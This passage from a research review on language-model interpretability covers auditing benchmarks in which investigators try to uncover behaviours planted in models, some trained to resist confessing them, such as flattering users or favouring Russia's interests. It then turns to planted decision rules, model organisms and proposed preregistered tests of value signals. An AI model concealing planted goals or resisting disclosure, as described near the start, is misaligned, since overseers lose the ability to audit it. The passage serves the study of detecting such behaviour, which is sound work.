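Tools that read or change activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one set of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. The investigator often ignored a useful tool or followed false leads, which caused some of the failures, so more capable investigators may do better.

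The benchmark tests whether an investigator can name a model's behaviour, which doesn't establish that the model has a goal. Several of the 14 behaviours are habits, such as flattering the user or becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Others sound more like goals, such as making the user emotionally attached or favouring Russia's interests. The investigator gets the same credit for naming either kind, and doesn't have to show that the model would find another way to get the same result if the old one stopped working.

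In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted something simpler and more exact, a hidden decision rule, in each of 720 copies of a small model. They trained each copy to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts, of which its rule used one to four. An AI investigator saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict others. For models not trained to explain themselves, the investigator was right 75.0% of the time without tools and 79.7% with the best tool, which estimates how much each fact contributes to the answer. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave no improvement.

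Zhong and colleagues could also check what each tool was measuring. The logit lens translates activations partway through a network into words. Which fact it was scoring explained 47% of the variation in its scores, while whether the rule used that fact explained only about 2%. For the best tool, the figures were 3% and 56%. The less useful tools mostly picked up what the input was about, which would have been hard to notice without a planted rule.

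### When the right value is known

Some tasks are simple enough that we can calculate the true value at every step. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on small machines that move between hidden states as symbols arrive. The agent chooses about half the symbols, and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but never the state, and earns one point if the machine finishes in an accepting state.

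In the simplest task, the agent wins if the sequence contains an even number of 1s. On the last step it has a 50% chance of being in control, in which case it can win for certain, and otherwise the result is a coin toss:

best possible value = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The count so far makes no difference, so the value is 0.75 at every earlier step too. An agent could therefore estimate the value perfectly until the last symbol without knowing whether the count is odd or even. It needs the count only to choose the right symbol at the end.

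Allchin measured reward and knowledge of the state separately. With a standard training method, agents reached about 80% of the best possible success rate on this task, where random play reaches 67%. A linear probe for the state beat guessing by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with about 46 points for networks trained directly to report the state. The network was therefore capable of representing the state, but training on reward had only partly taught it to do so.

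In a larger test, Allchin used machines in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state, so an agent that loses track of the state can't recover. The state probe failed on 86 of 103 agents. Most of those 86 also earned little reward, and few agents earned high reward without tracking the state. Reward is therefore a useful sign of what an agent has learned here, but not proof.

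Allchin used probes to look for the state, but researchers could use the same tasks to test probes for value. They could calculate the value under the agent's own policy, then check whether a value probe's output matches it and whether it still matches when they change how often the agent is in control.

### Do planted goals resemble natural ones?

A method that finds planted behaviours may be detecting traces of the training that planted them, rather than the behaviours themselves. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) by training the same quirks into small models in seven ways. The quirks were harmless, such as a preference for Italian food, and the researchers adjusted the training so that all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. If detection depended only on the quirk, it should have been about equally easy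 to detect in each of those models.

How easily a method can find a planted behaviour, or quirk, depends on how the model was trained to have it. One method, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led an investigator to the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating those models' outputs. Of the seven ways of planting the quirk, mixing it into a model's normal preference training is closest to how an unplanned preference might arise. This usually gave some of the lowest scores, averaging 10.8%. A method's success on a conventionally planted behaviour therefore probably overstates how well it would do on a natural one.

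Planting can also make a method look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that the original training had damaged them. Their conversation scored 85.7% as well as the unmodified model's, and they scored 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. When Wang and colleagues retrained the same rules with DPO, a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that regained most of their general ability. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens's success also correlated with the model's score on a general-knowledge test (0.76).

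This weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that a method that fails on planted rules is unlikely to work on real models, because planted rules are an easy case. The argument would hold if planting only made rules easier to find. But if planting also damages the network, the damage may partly explain a failure, at least for the logit lens. The evidence is correlational, but it means that a method could score higher or lower on planted models than on natural ones.

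The CoinRun agents may offer a way around both problems. Their tendency to run right came from ordinary training, not from anyone planting it, and researchers know it is there because they tested the agents with the coin moved. They can also change the tendency by varying the share of training levels that place the coin randomly. Agents trained with different shares may behave much alike when the coin is at the end but differently when it is elsewhere. A good test of a method for finding goals would be to apply it using only levels where the coin is at the end, then check whether it predicts which agents will follow the coin when it is moved.

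Researchers could do the same with language models during reinforcement learning. A superficial feature, such as a confident tone, would accompany every correct answer in one copy's training but only most of them in another's. If a method could predict from the copies' activations which one would keep the confident tone even when that meant giving a wrong answer, it would provide information about their goals that their training scores do not.

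## What would a fair test between rival accounts look like?

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, argued that some sciences advance much faster than others mainly because of their method. In molecular biology and high-energy physics, his examples of fast-moving fields, researchers wrote down several explanations for a result and devised an experiment in which each possible outcome would rule out at least one of them. They ran the experiment cleanly, then divided the surviving explanations into more specific ones and repeated the process.

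Platt took the advice to consider several explanations at once from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who thought that a scientist with only one theory grows fond of it and starts forcing the facts to fit it. The dopamine dispute shows some of this problem, since Jeong and colleagues chose which versions of TD learning to simulate against ANCCR, and Qian and colleagues later ran the simulations of ANCCR that counted against it.

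*Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* notes that Platt's article drew severe criticism for idealising the fields Platt favoured and for its treatment of the history and philosophy of science. Platt's method also needs definite predictions. A whole family of models, such as TD learning, rarely makes these, so each side has to propose one specific model with every part fixed.

### When the best-fitting model is wrong

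Researchers who model behaviour usually fit several models to the same choices and keep the one with the best score. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, point out that this ranks only the models somebody thought to include. For example, Demircan and colleagues found that Q-learning fit Llama's choices best, but they had compared it with only two other models.

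The ranking can also mislead when a better model is on the list. In *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) simulated a learner in a task where the good option sometimes turns bad. They fitted two models to its choices: one that repeats earlier choices and ignores reward, and one that stays with an option after a win and switches after a loss. The repeating model fitted better because the learner's choices came in long runs. But when the repeating model performs the task itself, it never learns to switch.

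Palminteri and colleagues recommend simulating every fitted model to see whether it produces the effect in question. Researchers can reject a model that can't, whatever its score. In their survey of about 300 papers from leading journals, up to 82% of the studies that used computational models had not run these simulations.

They also recommend simulating the rival accounts before collecting any data, to find a task on which their predictions differ. One of their examples asks why people's choices varied when they judged sequences of 2 to 16 images. If the noise arises when people choose, the variability should be the same for every sequence length, but if it arises as they take in each image, the variability should grow with length. It grew with length, as the second account predicts.

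### Can the true model win?

A good list of models is useful only if the experiment can tell them apart. Researchers can check this with model recovery. They simulate players that follow each model, fit every model to every simulated player, and count how often the model that generated the data comes out best.

The counts below are invented. They describe 100 simulated players of each kind in a game like Llama's. The researcher fits a set of models that does not include the policy learner.

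| True player | Q-learning wins | Running average wins | Copying the best episode wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 62 | 33 | 5 |
| Running average | 28 | 66 | 6 |
| Copying the best episode | 4 | 10 | 86 |
| Policy learner | 71 | 20 | 9 |

Suppose Q-learning wins on the real data. If the first three kinds of player were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the player uses Q-learning is 62/(62 + 28 + 4), or 66%. If a policy learner was just as likely, the chance falls to 62/165, or 38%, which a researcher who never simulated a policy learner would not know.

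The table's rows show how often each model wins on its own simulated data, and its columns show how often a winning model is the true one. In Wilson and Collins's example, a model that chooses at random always won on its own data, but it was the true model in only 54% of its wins. Another model won on only 30% of the datasets simulated from it, but 97% of its wins were correct. The results also depend on how noisy the simulated players are, so their noise should match that of the real players.

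A related check, parameter recovery, tests whether fitting a model to data returns the settings that produced the data. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports this check for models of choice among four options. It treats the settings fitted to a language model as a description of the closest match to the language model's choices, without assuming that it thinks as people do, which is a sensible limit on what any such fit can show.

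### Comparable tests on language models

A few recent experiments on language models test rival accounts against each other. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, based one of them on research with dogs. Dogs that could not stop a series of electric shocks mostly failed to learn how to escape new shocks a day later, while dogs that had received the same shocks but could stop them learned normally. The original explanation was that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. A later account holds that passivity is the default and that the dogs with control had learned to overcome it.

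Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a game with four possible answers. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both accounts predict that the twins will later learn a new task more slowly than the copies that had control, so comparing these two groups can't show which account is right. Schulz therefore included a third set of copies that received no rewards in the game. If lack of control does harm, the twins should learn the new task more slowly than the unrewarded copies. If control helps, the copies that had it should learn faster than the unrewarded ones.

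The copies with control learned faster than their twins in all eight pairs, by 4.02 percentage points of expected reward after costs. The unrewarded copies learned about as fast as the twins, so most of the difference was a benefit of control. The comparison was still confounded, because the copies with control had given the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and their twins in only 634. In a second experiment, Schulz trained both copies on the same prewritten answers, and the advantage remained. The models were small and from one family, and the experiment measured how fast they learn rather than what they represent.

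The maze experiment in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* is closer to the question of value. In 300 layouts per model, a gust of wind carries the agent onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points, and the text either announces this in advance or doesn't. The experiment tests whether a direction for good and bad outcomes carries information about the points still to come, beyond what surprise, position, turn and progress explain. But announcing an outcome doesn't change how often points arrive without a signal, which is what separated the accounts of dopamine in mice.

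### A proposed experiment

The experiment proposed below adapts Qian and colleagues' design to a language model. Its numbers are calculated predictions, not results.

The model plays a text game by typing "next" to see each new line, so its moves can't affect its points. Every round has five lines: a quiet line, a signal line, two waiting lines and a final line. The signals have meaningless names that change from game to game. In the starting version, signal A appears in 40% of rounds, and one point follows on the final line in 75% of those rounds. Signal B appears in 20% of rounds and never brings a point. In the other 40%, nothing happens.

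Four further versions each change one thing:

- Unannounced points: the empty rounds now bring a point 75% of the time, on the signal line, without any signal.
- Announced points: the empty rounds now show signal C, and a point follows on the final line 75% of the time.
- Common A: signal A appears in 80% of rounds and B in the other 20%.
- Double A: everything is as at the start, but each point after A counts as two.

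Each change raises the average from 0.3 to 0.6 points per round, so a signal that only reflects how well the game is going should rise equally in all four.

The researchers take an already proposed direction, such as the value axis or the preference vector, and read it at the last token of A's name. In the starting version, A appears about 24 times in a 60-round game, and the researchers use only the later appearances, when the model has had time to learn. To check that it has learned, they stop copies of the game after A and ask the model how likely a point is. Using copies keeps the question out of the main game, and *Same Outcome, Different Readout* used separate branches of the text in a similar way.

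Having the model bet on the points would be a poor substitute for this check. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo and Pan, 2026) concludes that language-model agents can represent useful information about future outcomes without reliably using it to choose. A model might therefore bet badly even with a good value estimate.

### What each account predicts

| What the signal at A reflects | Start | Unannounced points | Announced points | Common A | Double A |
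|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points, given A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Prediction error at A | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Classical contingency (ΔP) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Probability of A, given a point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence that a point will follow | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General positivity (points per round) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
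| Surprise at seeing A, in bits | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

Nobody knows how many units of activation correspond to one point, so only the pattern across a row matters. The versions with extra points separate expected points from contingency, and Double A separates expected points from confidence, which none of the earlier experiments on language models could do.

The prediction errors need an assumed state representation. The table assumes that the quiet line has a value of its own, that the model has learned how often each kind of round comes, and that every line of delay cuts the value of a point by a tenth. Once A has appeared, the discounted value is 0.75 × 0.9³, or 0.55. The error is this figure minus the value of the quiet line:

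| Version | Value of the quiet line | Prediction error at A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Unannounced points | 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Announced points | 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Common A | 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 | 0.11 |

All rounds have the same length, so points from later rounds add the same amount before and after A appears and don't affect the error.

The rows for classical contingency (ΔP) and the probability of A given a point can't be told apart, because they fall and recover together. A sixth version could separate them by halving the chance that A brings a point, with no extra points. That would halve ΔP but leave the probability of A given a point at 1.

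The probability of A given a point also only roughly approximates the retrospective account. ANCCR subtracts A's base rate, which gives 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 across the five versions. These numbers are fairly close to the pattern for prediction error. The clearest difference is that ANCCR's number is the same whether or not the game announces the extra points. A full prediction would require running the ANCCR code with settings that its supporters choose.

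A single row oversimplifies confidence. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's stated confidence, which may also reflect broader uncertainty, from the gap between its scores for the possible answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found an internal confidence signal just before a model answered a multiple-choice question, but almost none at the end of the question, before the model had seen the options. A confidence signal might therefore be missing at A's name and appear only when someone asks for a forecast, so the researchers should measure it at both points.

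General positivity is a serious rival explanation for the value axis in particular. Jiang and colleagues found that the words their axis makes more likely include Chinese expressions for "go further" and "bonus points".

### Changing the assumptions

The predicted error at A changes with the assumptions about what the model tracks:

| Assumption | Start | Unannounced points | Announced points | Common A |
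|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quiet line has a value, and delay costs a tenth per line | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The quiet line has a value, and delay costs nothing | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The quiet line has no value, and delay costs a tenth per line | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the quiet line has no value, the error at A never changes in these four versions and exactly matches expected points. Readings on the final line would still distinguish prediction error from expected points, because the error should be positive when the point comes and negative when it doesn't.

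The middle row is a bigger problem, because a language model has no obvious reason to care whether a point comes three lines later. Without discounting, the error at A is the chance of a point after A minus the overall chance of a point. A little algebra turns this into

error at A = P(point, given A) − P(point) = P(no A) × ΔP

In the first three versions, P(no A) is 0.6, so the error is always 0.6 times the classical contingency. Warning the model about the extra points would therefore make no difference, although a warning made a large difference in the mice. A researcher who expected the mouse result could wrongly reject the prediction-error account.

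Common A avoids this problem. It leaves ΔP at 0.75 but lowers P(no A) from 0.6 to 0.2, so the error falls to a third of its starting size with or without discounting. Surprise falls too, but Double A separates surprise from prediction error. The researchers should also measure discounting beforehand, in separate games that vary the delay after a signal, and use the result to set the predictions for announced and unannounced points.

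### The choice of baseline can decide the result

Subtracting the reading on the quiet line just before A from the reading at A can make a pure value signal look like a prediction error. A researcher might choose this obvious baseline because activations drift over a long text. But if the signal is value, the subtraction leaves the change in value, which shrinks, as a prediction error would, when extra points make the quiet line more valuable.

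Subtracting the reading at B causes the opposite mistake. If the signal is a prediction error and the quiet line is worth V, the readings are

at A: 0.55 − V

at B: 0 − V

The difference is 0.55 in each of the first four versions, whatever V is, so a pure prediction error would look like expected points. Both baselines sound reasonable, and a researcher who tried each could find support for either account. The safest main measure is the plain reading at A, compared across versions of the game with the same names and matched wording.

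### Fixing the terms in advance

The baseline is one of many choices that researchers should fix before they see any results. Preregistration puts those choices on a dated public record. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models are swayed by an irrelevant number, as people are, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so without preregistration a researcher could have chosen a combination to support almost any conclusion.

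Her template has researchers report the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for excluding data and the history of pilot tests. A study of internal activity should also report the layer, the token position, the method for computing the direction and the baseline.

Some recent work on language models follows similar rules. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) registered competing accounts of how a model's internal reading of a motive relates to the motive it expresses, along with the rule for choosing a layer and the results that would favour each account. The results favoured one account for two of the four motives and another account for the other two. In an earlier registered study, the same researchers measured their indices against a different reference from the one they had planned, and they disclosed the change.

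*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists every registered prediction with its outcome, including the failures, but still withholds ten of the registered files. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the researchers wrote a table of predictions from three hypotheses before one of their experiments, but kept the dated record in their own repository. An outside registry would be more convincing, because outsiders can't check when a private file was written.

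Registration doesn't stop a researcher from choosing a weak version of the rival theory. Adversarial collaboration does more about that. People who disagree design the experiment together, and each side commits to its own predictions. For the text game, supporters of each account would supply the code and settings for their model instance, and they would run model recovery together. A group with no stake in the result would then run the game. The two sides would also have to agree on which results would make them give way:

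| Account of the signal | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Expected points | The reading at A falls when extra points arrive, or doesn't rise for Double A |
| Prediction error, with a value for the quiet line | The reading doesn't fall for Common A |
| Classical contingency | The reading falls for Common A |
| Probability of A, given a point | The reading doesn't fall when extra points arrive |
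| Confidence | The reading rises for Double A |
| General positivity | The reading falls in any version |

Several of these entries depend on a reading staying the same, and a noisy experiment can easily miss a change. The sides therefore need to agree on how small a change must be to count as no change. For example, they could require the whole confidence interval for the change to lie within a tenth of the gap between A and B in the starting version.

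A fair test also needs enough games. Suppose readings vary between games with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the scale of the predictions. Fewer than ten games per version would usually be enough to detect the fall from 0.33 to 0.03, but it would take about 95 per version to detect the difference between 0.03 and 0.11 four times out of five.

### New tasks and new models

The researchers could develop their analysis on the starting version and the two versions with extra points, and not use Common A or Double A until they have settled every part of it. They could also repeat the test with the same probabilities in a different story, such as a farm where certain clouds precede a good harvest, because a direction that responds only to the words of a points game would fail there.

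Testing several model families matters because many of the directions in earlier sections worked in one model and failed in another. Vaccaro points out that a researcher can test six models and report only the three that worked, so researchers should name every model in the registration and promise to report results from all of them.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, go further and propose registering the experiment first, then running it on the next suitable model to be released, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. They used two tasks with known answers and looked for prompts and settings that produced a false result on one model. In about 73% of cases, the false result did not recur on the next model. In their own registered test, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

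The 73% is less impressive than it looks for one of the tasks. A result there counted as false if at least 53 of 100 answers favoured the wrong conclusion. With coin tosses, that would happen about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would disappear in a fresh set of tosses about 69% of the time. The idea is still useful, but in the text game the next model would need open weights so that researchers could read its activations. They would also have to register the method for finding a direction, not the direction itself, because a direction from one model means nothing in another.

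Researchers should also run the same analysis on a small network with a value estimate they built in, as in the planted-goal experiments. If the test can't recognise a known value signal, its result on a language model would mean little. The readings alone would not establish that the model uses the signal. That requires the intervention tests described in earlier sections. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a probe could read confidence information even at positions where steering had no effect.

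### Is it too early, or too expensive?

Vaccaro replies to several objections to preregistration. Horton and colleagues argue that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because they make it easier to keep trying until something works. Another objection is that strict plans discourage surprising discoveries. She replies that researchers can still explore freely if they label the results as exploratory, and can then register a follow-up.

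The proposed game would take little compute to run. At about 12 tokens per line, a game of 60 rounds takes some 3,600 tokens, so 95 games of each of the five versions would take about 1.7 million tokens per model. Most of the effort would go into getting rival researchers to agree on predictions.

The objection that such tests are premature is harder to answer. Platt describes a 1958 meeting where the physicist Leo Szilard said that proteins could be made in only about five ways, so a few experiments would distinguish them. A cell biologist objected that no two cells have the same properties. Research on language models may be closer to the cell biologist's position, since nobody has a complete list of what an internal signal could represent. A test of seven candidates could reject six and favor the seventh only because the correct one was not included.

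That is a good reason to let people search for signals without a registered plan, but it is a weaker one once a paper calls its finding a value neuron or a dopamine neuron, because using that name means choosing one candidate over the others. The game can also reject all seven candidates. If the readings at A rose only for Common A, for example, no row of the table would fit, and the researchers would know that their list was incomplete.
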